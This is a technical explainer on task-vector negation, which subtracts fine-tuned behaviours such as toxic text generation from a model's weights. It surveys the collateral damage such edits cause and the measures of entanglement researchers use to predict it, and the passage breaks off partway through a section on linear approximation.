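# Collateral damage from subtracting a concept from a model's weights

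## How a behaviour is subtracted from a model's weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's output for each input. Task-vector negation weakens one behaviour by editing the weights directly. An engineer trains a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour, records how much each weight changed, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Researchers have tried the method on toxic text, biased text and image-recognition skills.

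A network does not store each behaviour in separate weights. The same weights may help produce both insults and ordinary sentences, so changing them to suppress insults can make ordinary sentences worse. *Collateral damage* is the loss of performance that the edit causes on abilities it was not meant to change. Anyone using the method needs to know what predicts this damage, how to measure it, and whether a better edit can avoid it.

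### Weights and fine-tuning

A large language model has billions of weights (175 billion in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Training adjusts them by repeating one step many times. The model makes predictions on some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would raise the loss for each weight. It shifts each weight slightly in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a narrower dataset, starting from the pre-trained weights, θ_pre, and ending with new weights, θ_ft.

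Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights are stored in rectangular tables, or matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The model then computes with W₀ + BA. At the width of GPT-3, a square matrix of 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 2 have 49,152 in total. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect until training begins.

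After training, an engineer can merge BA into the matrix by adding it, and can later subtract it to restore the original model. Negation instead subtracts BA from a model that never contained it, which moves the weights in the direction opposite to the change made in training.

### Building the task vector and subtracting it

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the method its present form. They defined the task vector as the difference, weight by weight, between the fine-tuned model and the model it started from:

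τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Suppose that fine-tuning on toxic comments moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and another from −0.20 to −0.21. The entries of τ for these weights are +0.03 and −0.01. Negation multiplies the whole vector by a positive coefficient λ and subtracts it:

θ_edited = θ − λτ

With λ = 0.5 the two weights end at 0.485 and −0.195. At λ = 0 the weights don't change, and a larger λ moves them further. The model θ that receives the edit is usually θ_pre, though the formula works for any model of the same architecture. With LoRA the task vector for a matrix is BA, and the engineer can negate it by flipping the sign of one factor, but not both, because that would leave the product unchanged.

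*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) attributes the ability of weight arithmetic to produce a working model to the models' shared starting point. A network's hidden units have no fixed order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch therefore have unrelated orderings, and subtracting one's weights from the other's gives a meaningless result. Models fine-tuned from the same original inherit its ordering. They also tend to stay close together in a region of low loss, so the loss does not rise steeply along a straight line between two of them. Under standard assumptions, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This bound supports averaging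 models, but negation produces a model outside the segment between the original and the fine-tuned model, where the bound does not apply, so the case for negation has to rest on experiment.

### The founding experiments

Ilharco and colleagues ran their first test on CLIP, a family of networks that match images with text and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting label. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP separately on each of eight tasks: car models, textures, satellite photographs (two datasets), traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and scenes. Each task was in turn the *target*, the ability to remove. The *control*, an ability that should survive, was object recognition, measured on the broad ImageNet benchmark.

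The second test concerned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 language models on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, subtracted the resulting vector, generated a thousand passages and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. To provoke toxicity they opened each passage with a sentence about not caring whether it was controversial. The control was perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

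exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

so a perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Each test included two comparisons. One used a random vector, scaled layer by layer to the length of the task vector, to measure the effect of an arbitrary change of that size. The other used gradient ascent, which trains on the target examples but changes the weights to increase the loss, whereas fine-tuning reduces it. The table gives the results of Ilharco and colleagues for ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model they used, and for GPT-2 Large.

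| Edit | Accuracy on the eight targets (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Toxic passages (%) | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Negation | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | above 10¹⁰ |

Negation lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points on average and ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but target accuracy by only 3.9 points, so the direction of the task vector matters. Gradient ascent removed the target by severely damaging the whole model. In the language test, negation reduced the share of toxic passages from GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning the model on non-toxic comments, the more obvious remedy, reduced the share only to 1.8% and raised perplexity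 more than negation did, to 17.2. Negation had less effect on smaller models, and the toxic share for GPT-2 Small fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

These are strong results, but the loss on the controls was small because the team limited it in advance. The experiments measured how far negation could reduce the target within that limit. For CLIP, the team tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest one that preserved at least 95% of ImageNet accuracy. *Retention*, a control's score after the edit divided by its score before, was between 95.8% and 96.6% for the three CLIP models, just above the 95% floor. For GPT-2, the team kept the highest value that held perplexity within 0.5 points of the original, and the edited GPT-2 Large is right at that limit.

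The comparison with gradient ascent also needs correcting, because only negation had a tuned coefficient. In the same paper's appendix, the team went only part of the way from the original CLIP model to the gradient-ascent model. Most of the damage disappeared, and the trade-off between target and control was better than with negation.

Results for individual tasks vary widely around these averages. Subtraction took ViT-L/14 from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on scenes and from 77.8% to 32.0% on cars. Scenes and cars are the tasks whose pictures most resemble ImageNet. Because λ stops rising once ImageNet accuracy has dropped by a twentieth, a target that shared a great deal with ImageNet would show weak forgetting rather than a large loss of ImageNet accuracy. Ilharco and colleagues checked for this by leaving vehicles out of the ImageNet test for cars,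 and buildings and landforms out of the test for scenes. This made little difference, as accuracy after the edit fell to 48.1% instead of 50.8% on scenes and did not change on cars.

The results fitted a different pattern better, with subtraction working best where fine-tuning had raised accuracy most. Fine-tuning had added 49 points on traffic signs, but only about 15 on cars and 14 on scenes. The team guessed that a small gain leaves the task vector without a clear direction, and inferred that behaviours a model already shows strongly are harder to subtract. Those may well be the behaviours of most interest for safety work.

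The larger gap is in the choice of controls. ImageNet and Wikipedia text are broad tests, and neither is an *adjacent ability*, meaning a control close to the target in content or in how the model computes it. The targets were also mostly unrelated to one another, with task vectors nearly at right angles. The most closely related were handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits. But the negation results pair each target only with ImageNet, so they don't show how well CLIP read house numbers after handwritten digits were subtracted. The toxicity test has the same gap, since a model could lose much of its ability to recognise insults, which a content moderator would want to keep, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed.

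### Negation and unlearning by further training

Negation attracted safety researchers for practical reasons. Harmful behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to rule out by specification, and negation needs only a demonstration. The edit itself is one pass of multiplication and subtraction. It needs no training data if the vector already exists, and the edited model runs at the same speed as before. Changing the strength means changing one number, though choosing that number well takes some data because someone has to test the controls. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists toxic and biased output among the behaviours that researchers have since tried to suppress this way.

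The main alternative is to keep training. Machine unlearning, the wider field, grew out of privacy law and the demand that a model forget particular records. Its usual methods work from two collections of examples. The *forget set* D_f holds what the model should no longer produce, and the *retain set* D_r holds what it should go on doing as before. In the notation of Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gradient ascent uses the forget set alone and minimises

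−L(D_f; θ)

where L is the ordinary loss. The standard repair adds a term that rewards good performance on the retain set, with a weight α to balance the two:

−L(D_f; θ) + α L(D_r; θ)

Gradient ascent tends to diverge because the loss it maximises has no upper limit. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right text, so it keeps growing as that probability approaches zero, and the weights never reach a point where they should stop changing. Fine-tuning *towards* a behaviour minimises a loss that cannot fall below zero, and the resulting task vector has a definite length. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges and suggests that it is therefore less prone to removing too much. The paper also warns that the damage still accumulates when an operator removes several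 things in succession.

Negation is simple, but it does not use a retain set. The task vector contains every weight change that helped the copy learn the target, and the method does not identify which of those changes affect weights that other abilities need. It scales them all by the same λ. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, a survey by Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), credits task vectors with removing the target and extending the removal to unseen examples. It does not credit them with locality, its term for leaving everything else as it was.

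An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that the broad controls of 2022 could miss damage to knowledge closely related to what is removed. They trained a small Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of this material, called the forget set, and keep the rest. For each removal, they built a task vector from the forget set alone and subtracted it from the model's weights. The model retained its knowledge of real authors and world facts well, but not its knowledge of the other invented authors, which it should also have kept. Before the edit, it needed on average about the first quarter of an answer about them to complete the rest word for word; afterwards, it needed about four-fifths. Part of the damage came from the coefficient, which the team left at 1 for plain subtraction. In a further test, a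 smaller constant gave reasonable results, but only at the right value, and the results were very sensitive to that choice.

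## What it means for two abilities to share structure

When Cai and colleagues subtracted some invented authors from a model, its answers about the other authors got much worse. A common explanation for such damage is that the target and the control are *entangled*, meaning they share something inside the network. Researchers use the word for several quantities. Some researchers compare the weight changes that training on each ability produces, while others compare the model's outputs or its internal activity. Two abilities can overlap almost completely by one measure and not at all by another, so a claim about entanglement means little without a definition. In the formulas below, A is the target and B is a control.

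### The same weights

The most literal kind of sharing occurs when training on A and training on B change the same individual weights. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, a method for combining several fine-tuned models into one, split each task vector into signs and magnitudes:

τ = γ ⊙ μ, with γ = sgn(τ) and μ = |τ|

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Fine-tuning changes many weights by amounts that hardly matter, so the team first trims each vector. They keep the 20% of entries with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero, which left performance about the same in their tests. A weight has a *sign conflict* if its entries in the two trimmed vectors have opposite signs, and the measure is the fraction of weights in conflict.

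In a model with ten weights, training on A might change weights 1 and 4 the most, and training on B might change weights 4 and 7 the most. If each vector keeps only those largest changes, weight 4 is the only weight in both. If A raised it by 0.03 and B lowered it by 0.02, the two vectors have opposite signs on one of the model's ten weights.

Sign conflicts cause trouble in merging because opposite changes cancel when added. Negation subtracts A's vector, so the trouble arises when A and B changed a weight in the same direction. If both raised weight 4, subtracting A's vector lowers a weight that B's training raised. Sign conflicts are also not reliable evidence that two tasks differ, since Yadav and colleagues found them even between models fine-tuned on the same task.

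### The same direction

Cosine similarity compares two whole task vectors, with all their weights at once:

cos(τ_A, τ_B) = (τ_A · τ_B) / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

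Two abilities can have a cosine of 0 even when they use the same weights. Suppose that A changes two weights by +0.03 and +0.01, and that B changes them by +0.01 and −0.03. The changes have the same sign on the first weight and opposite signs on the second, so their products, +0.0003 and −0.0003, cancel, and the cosine is exactly 0.

Even a small cosine can be far larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√n in size, which is 0.0001 for a model with 100 million weights. A cosine of 0.05 is 500 times that. In the CLIP experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, most pairs of task vectors had cosines near zero, but the vectors for the two sets of satellite photographs had a higher cosine, as did those for the digit tasks.

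### The same subspace

Within one layer, the task vector is a matrix ΔW that adds a change to the layer's output for each input. The column space of ΔW is the set of all output changes it can produce. Two updates may have overlapping column spaces even if their cosine similarity is zero.

*Principal angles* describe how two such spaces are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in A's space and any direction in B's. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) compute them in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* with the singular value decomposition, ΔW = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the column space, and Σ holds the strength of the update along each one. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto that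 space. The eigenvalues of P_A P_B (the factors by which it scales directions it does not turn) are the squared cosines of the principal angles.

If a layer has three outputs, and A's update can change only the first and second while B's can change only the first and third, the two spaces are planes that meet in a line. Their principal angles are 0° and 90°, so they share one direction and differ in the other. Real task vectors rarely line up exactly, so Damirchi and colleagues treat a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which for two task vectors corresponds to an angle below about 23°. They define "shared" relative to the pool of task vectors being compared, so the same vector can split into shared and unshared parts differently in a different pool.

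There is a difficulty with full fine-tuning, which usually changes a layer at least slightly in every direction. For a square matrix, the column space is then the whole output space, and every principal angle between two such updates is zero. *Mode Subspace Overlap* (MSO), from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, avoids this by keeping only the strongest directions. For each update, one chooses the smallest number k of directions whose squared strengths make up a fraction η of the total. With the kept directions as the columns of Q_A and Q_B,

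MSO = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖²_F / min(k_A, k_B)

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles, so it is 0 for perpendicular spaces and 1 when one space contains the other.

In the example with two planes, MSO is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is below the 2/3 expected by chance. Ponkshe and colleagues give the expected value for random subspaces as max(k_A, k_B)/d, where d is the number of outputs. It is high here because two planes in three dimensions always meet in at least a line. For two planes in a layer with 4,096 outputs, the chance value would be about 0.0005, so an MSO of 0.5 would be far above chance. MSO also gives every kept direction the same importance. The same paper's *energy-kept ratio* accounts for size by measuring the fraction of one update's squared size that lies inside a chosen subspace.

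The weight measures can disagree sharply, even in a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Training on A might change only the weight from the first input to the first output, while training on B changes only the weight from the second input to the first output. The updates' cosine is then 0 because they change different weights, but their MSO is 1 because both change only the first output. Subtracting A's update would not change the layer's output when only the second input is nonzero. A high MSO therefore means that two updates change the same outputs of a layer, but possibly in response to different inputs.

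All of these weight measures require a task vector for the control, made by fine-tuning another copy of the model. That vector records how the model changes when it gets better at B. If the original model is already good at B, the vector may be small and may contain little information about the weights B already relies on. This is a serious limitation for broad controls such as ordinary fluency.

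### Similar outputs

A different approach is to ignore the weights and compare what the two fine-tuned models do with the same inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, run both models on the test inputs for A and for B. From each output they subtract that model's average output on the test set, which removes any constant preference for one answer. They then take the cosine between the two models' centred outputs, ỹ_A and ỹ_B, on each input and average it:

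α̂ = ½ [mean over D_A of cos(ỹ_A, ỹ_B) + mean over D_B of cos(ỹ_A, ỹ_B)]

D_A and D_B are the two sets of test inputs, which need no labels. The proofs use a simplified model in which a single pattern determines the label for each task, written as a unit vector μ. The theoretical correlation is α = μ_Aᵀμ_B, the cosine between the two patterns, and α̂ is its practical substitute.

Their example uses coloured digits, which the model must sort into odd and even. In the first task, 95% of the odd digits are red and 95% of the even digits are green. If colour has no connection with parity in the second task, the output correlation is 0.164. If 90% of the second task's odd digits are red, the correlation is 0.891, and if only 5% are red, it is −0.849. The model has to tell odd from even in every case, so the strongly negative value must come from the models' use of colour as a shortcut, which the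 description "telling odd from even" leaves out.

### Overlapping representations

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which are the network's internal representation of that input. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, define overlap here as a matter of sets. They treat each column of a layer's weight matrix as extracting one feature, with activation z_k. A task's feature set I contains every feature to which the output is sensitive on that task's inputs:

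I_A = { k : the average of |∂f/∂z_k| over A's inputs is above zero }

Tasks A and B overlap if their feature sets, I_A and I_B, share at least one feature. Ideally, recognising cars and recognising digits would use separate features, but according to the paper, real tasks often share them. Whether a shared feature causes interference depends on how A's task vector changes the model's outputs on B's inputs. The paper expresses this condition using the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weights.

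Features can also overlap by degrees. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, represent each feature by a direction v of length 1 in the space of activations, and define its entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

The absolute value is there because opposite directions are as hard to edit separately as identical ones. If "polite" pointed exactly away from "rude", any push against rudeness would also be a push towards politeness. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network has more features than dimensions. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of about 0.43 or more. This minimum falls quickly in larger spaces. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions it is only about 0.015, so having more features than dimensions does not by itself force large overlaps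 in a big model.

Most unlearning research compares sets of examples instead of single features. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied image classifiers and introduced the *Entanglement Score*. They feed the forget set and the retain set to the original model and record each example's embedding φ, the activations just before the final classifying layer. The score divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between them:

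ES = [ mean over D_r of ‖φ − μ_r‖² + mean over D_f of ‖φ − μ_f‖² ] / [ ½ (‖μ_r − μ‖² + ‖μ_f − μ‖²) ]

Here μ_r and μ_f are the average embeddings of the two sets, and μ is the average over all examples. The idea comes from a ratio in *Unraveling Meta-Learning* (2020) that measures how well a network separates classes.

Suppose an embedding is a single number, with retain examples at 1 and 3 and forget examples at 7 and 9. The spread terms add up to 2 and the separation is 9, so the score is 0.22. If the forget examples move to 3 and 5, the separation falls to 1 and the score rises to 2. The score has no upper limit, and its scale varies from case to case. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Zhao and colleagues built splits with low, medium and high scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Their low split for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, scored 964. The score also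 depends on the relative size of the sets. In the first example, a much larger retain set at the same positions would move the overall average towards the retain examples and halve the score.

For language models, the same ratio is called the *Variance Entanglement Score*. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, compute it from 1,024 texts per subject area, averaging the final layer's activations over each text and scaling the result to length 1. They report only how much a pair's score changes relative to a baseline model, because absolute values are not comparable between pairs of subjects. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, leave out the factor ½, so their scores are half as large. Numbers from different papers may therefore not be comparable even for identical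 data.

A ratio of variances can also fail to reflect the shape of the data. If the control examples formed a ring around the target examples, the two averages would coincide and the score would be infinite, even though no control example was near a target example. Both language-model papers therefore also use distances between the whole distributions. One of these, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how far the points of one set would have to move to reproduce the other.

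The *overlap coefficient* κ deals with regions directly. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, define it for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step under the guidance of a written prompt. For each prompt they record the average activation in a layer where the model combines text and image. A concept's activation region R contains the activations from all prompts whose pictures show the concept, thickened by a radius ρ. Then

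κ(A) = vol(R_A ∩ ⋃ R_B) / vol(R_A)

where ⋃ R_B is the union of the regions of all other concepts. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and it isn't symmetric. If a region of volume 10 shares a volume of 4 with a region of volume 40, the overlap is 0.4 of the first and 0.1 of the second.

Nobody can compute these volumes in a space with many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They generate pictures from 50 prompts per concept and count the fraction of the target's activations that lie within a set distance of an activation of a neighbouring concept. That distance is the median distance between two of the target's own activations. For horse the estimate is 0.81, or 0.78 with mare as the only neighbour. For castle it is 0.27, although castle has six neighbours, including palace and fortress. Because the estimate is based on samples rather than volume, it gives more weight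 to the parts of the region that prompts reach most often. It also varies by layer, ranging across six layers from 0 to 0.39 for castle and from 0.48 to 0.86 for horse.

### One ability as part of another

Sometimes B needs A to work. Ilharco and colleagues say that traffic-sign recognition requires digit recognition, and a speed-limit sign is indeed hard to classify without reading its number. The dependence is one-way, since reading digits requires no knowledge of traffic signs.

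Dependence has no standard formula, but one can state it as a ceiling. Let s_A and s_B be a model's scores on the two abilities, and let c be the score on A that guessing would give. B depends on A if

max { s_B(θ′) : s_A(θ′) ≤ c } < s_B(θ)

In words, every setting θ′ of the weights that leaves the model no better than guessing at A also makes it worse at B than the original model θ. No one can search all possible weights, so in practice one has to judge dependence from the content of the tasks, which can mislead. For example, a network might learn each speed-limit sign as a single picture, without being able to read digits elsewhere. Dependence can also be partial, since some signs, such as stop signs, have no digits. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) lists removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it among the problems its methods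 leave open.

The measures differ in what someone must have to compute them:

| Measure | Range | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sign conflict | 0 to 1 | Task vectors for A and B |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | Task vectors for A and B |
| Principal angles | 0° to 90° | Task vectors for A and B, layer by layer |
| Mode Subspace Overlap | 0 to 1 | The same, and a choice of η |
| Output correlation | −1 to 1 | Both fine-tuned models and test inputs for A and B |
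| Feature entanglement E | 0 to 1 | The original model and a direction for each feature |
| Entanglement Score, Variance Entanglement Score | 0 upwards | The original model and example inputs for A and B |
| Overlap coefficient κ | 0 to 1 | The original model and prompts for A and its neighbours |
| Dependence | Yes or no, or by degree | Knowledge of what each task involves |

The representation measures don't require a fine-tuned copy of the model, so an engineer can calculate them before building a task vector. For the same reason, they contain no information about the edit.

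### Entanglement and localization

Wybitul and colleagues distinguish entanglement from *localization*, which people often confuse with it. Localization concerns where in the network's weights a single ability resides, while entanglement is a relation between two abilities, and neither determines the other.

How localized two abilities are doesn't determine whether they share a direction. Suppose a model has four weights, and training on A or on B increases only the first. Both abilities are perfectly localized and have the same direction, so editing that weight to remove A would also alter B. Now suppose that A changes the four weights by +1, +1, +1 and +1, and B changes them by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Neither ability is localized, but the cosine between the two sets of changes is 0. So even if a harmful behaviour depends on only a small part of a network, removing it may damage useful abilities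 that depend on the same part.

### Where the definitions come apart

Recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and recognising house numbers in photographs (SVHN) seem to share structure by some measures but may not by others. Damirchi and colleagues note that the two tasks share digit shapes but differ in background, style and colour. The cosine between their task vectors is one of the highest among the CLIP tasks, and Ilharco and colleagues report that adding the MNIST vector improves accuracy on SVHN. Both tasks also have the same ten possible answers. An Entanglement Score could still be low, because if the network's embeddings strongly reflect style, grey pen strokes and colour photographs will form two well-separated clusters. Neither task is a component of the other, since both rely on a third ability, knowing the shapes of digits.

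The representations of horses and donkeys overlap, but neither ability obviously depends on the other. Wang and colleagues estimate that donkeys alone cover 0.41 of the horse region, yet a model does not need to draw a horse in order to draw a donkey. Part of what they share is context, because both animals stand in fields and carry saddles. Shared prompt wording does not seem to explain the overlap, because the estimate uses the same templates for every concept, changing only the concept word, and Wang and colleagues found negligible overlap with unrelated concepts. The text encoder need not be the source either. They found no measurable overlap for any of five targets in one encoder used by the image model FLUX, whereas nine of ten concepts overlapped in an encoder used by another model, SDXL.

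Writing insults and recognising them is a harder case. A model might have an internal direction that is active whenever a text is insulting, with one set of weights using it to label comments as abusive and another using it to choose abusive words. Fine-tuning the model to write insults could strengthen the connection to word choice, or it could make the direction itself more active. Subtracting the first change would suppress the writing without affecting recognition, while subtracting the second would weaken both. A measure of the original model's representations would give the same value in both cases, even though the two edits have very different consequences. The Entanglement Score is even less informative if the insults to be recognised are the same texts the model was trained to write. The two sets of inputs are then identical, so their separation is zero and the score is infinite,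 regardless of how the network processes them.

Experiments that changed models' training data suggest that writing toxic text and detecting it have something in common. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that removing toxic text from a model's training data lowered the score of a toxicity detector built on the model's representations, but only by 0.05, to 0.73. Li, Chen and colleagues instead added posts from the forum 4chan, after which their models both wrote more toxic text and detected it better. Neither experiment subtracted a task vector, so neither shows which of the two imagined changes fine-tuning would make. If there is any dependence, writing toxic text probably depends on detecting it and not the reverse. Deliberately insulting someone seems to require some sense of what is insulting, but a moderator can recognise an insult without being good at composing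 one.

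## Why subtracting one ability can damage another

Much of what researchers know about this damage comes from model merging, where engineers add task vectors instead of subtracting them. To combine the skills of several fine-tuned copies in one model without further training, an engineer adds each copy's task vector, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the pretrained weights. The merged model is usually worse at each task than the copy trained for it, because each vector also changes the outputs on the other tasks' inputs. This effect, called *interference*, can harm some tasks much more than others. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), Cao, Ran and colleagues merged eight copies of the language model Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a different language-understanding test. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only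 from 95.4% to 93.6%, while accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 73.2% to 38.0%.

### Interference in merged models

Yadav and colleagues traced interference to two causes, both of which shrink a change that some task needs. First, each task vector contains many small, redundant changes, which dilute an important change to the same weight when the vectors are averaged. If one copy of the model needs a weight to rise by 0.06 and two others leave it almost where it was, the average rise is only about 0.02. Second, task vectors can have a sign conflict, where they change the same weight in opposite directions and the changes partly cancel.

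After trimming the task vectors, the TIES-Merging method adds up the remaining positive and negative changes to each weight separately and chooses the sign with the larger total in absolute value. It then averages only the changes with that sign and multiplies the result by a coefficient. Suppose three copies change a weight by +0.06, +0.01 and −0.02, and trimming removes the +0.01. A plain average of the original changes would be about 0.017, but TIES-Merging chooses the positive sign and keeps the full 0.06 before applying the coefficient.

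Yadav and colleagues found that the signs of the large changes matter much more than the signs of the small ones. They used eleven language tasks and (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of scaling factors. As they randomly reversed more of the signs among the largest 20% or 30% of changes in a task vector, performance on its task fell steadily. Reversing signs among the remaining 70% or 80% had little effect. When they took the elected signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1.

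Sign conflicts are nevertheless a poor guide to which tasks will interfere. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their eight Qwen models with five different methods and looked for measures that correlated with the loss in accuracy. Neither the share of weights with different signs nor the cosine between task vectors had a statistically significant correlation with the loss under any method. The similarity of the two models' final-layer activations on the same inputs had one under four of the five. The test is small, and the 28 pairs are not independent because they come from only eight models, so it can't rule out a moderate effect of sign conflicts. But it suggests that comparing weight changes alone is not enough, because the same change to a weight can have a large effect on one input and none on another.

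### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, therefore stated the condition for clean arithmetic in terms of inputs and outputs. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t. No input may belong to two tasks. A model has *weight disentanglement* for a group of task vectors if, over some range of coefficients,

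f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_pre + α_tτ_t) for every x in D_t

and the output equals f(x; θ_pre) for every x that belongs to none of the tasks. Each vector then changes the model only on its own task's inputs. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, describes this as a match between directions in weight space and local areas of the function that the network computes.

For the negation of a single target A, the condition reduces to

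f(x; θ_pre − λτ_A) = f(x; θ_pre) for every x outside D_A

which is exactly the absence of collateral damage on other inputs. It doesn't guarantee that the edit removes the target. It also has nothing to say about a control that uses the target's own inputs. If the target is replying to an insult with another insult, and the control is labelling that same insult as abusive, both abilities start from the same text, and the definition excludes the case.

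Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the shortfall for two tasks with the *disentanglement error*:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ_{t=1,2} E_{x from task t} [ dist( f(x; θ_pre + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

E means the average over a task's inputs. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 otherwise. If adding the second vector changes 10% of the labels on the first task, and adding the first vector changes 4% on the second, ξ is 0.14.

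The measure was designed for merging, but it also covers negation. Setting α₁ = −λ and α₂ = 0 makes the first term zero, because that term compares the edited model with itself. The second term is the share of the control's labels that the edit changes. This share is an upper limit on the loss of accuracy, since some of the changed labels may already have been wrong.

For CLIP, ξ was small in a region around the pretrained weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. The low error seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised networks of the smallest size, ViT-B/32, the copies averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model averaged 5.5%, about the same as before any training.

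They also asked whether task arithmetic works because fine-tuned networks behave almost linearly. A *linearised* model replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the pretrained weights:

f_lin(x; θ_pre + τ) = f(x; θ_pre) + τ · J(x)

J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ_pre. In this model, a task vector has the same effect on an input whatever other vectors are present. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with two linearised versions. The first applies a task vector from ordinary fine-tuning to the linearised model, and the second fine-tunes the linearised model itself. The table shows their negation results, averaged over the eight CLIP targets, with λ again chosen to keep at least 95% of ImageNet accuracy.

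| Method | Target, ViT-B/32 (%) | ImageNet, ViT-B/32 (%) | Target, ViT-L/14 (%) | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.4 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| Linearised afterwards | 14.8 | 60.3 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| Linearised from the start | 10.9 | 60.8 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

The linearised models forgot considerably more of the target while losing nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. This is good evidence that some of the interference in ordinary networks comes from their nonlinearity. But linearity doesn't explain everything that task arithmetic can do. When the team added all eight ordinary vectors to the linearised ViT-B/32, average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary network, which benefited from effects that the linear approximation omits.

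### How the edit changes an output

The linear approximation is still the simplest way to see where damage comes from. For a benign input x, one that has nothing to do with the target, subtracting λτ changes the output by approximately

f(x; θ − λτ) − f(x; θ) ≈ −λ τ · J(x)

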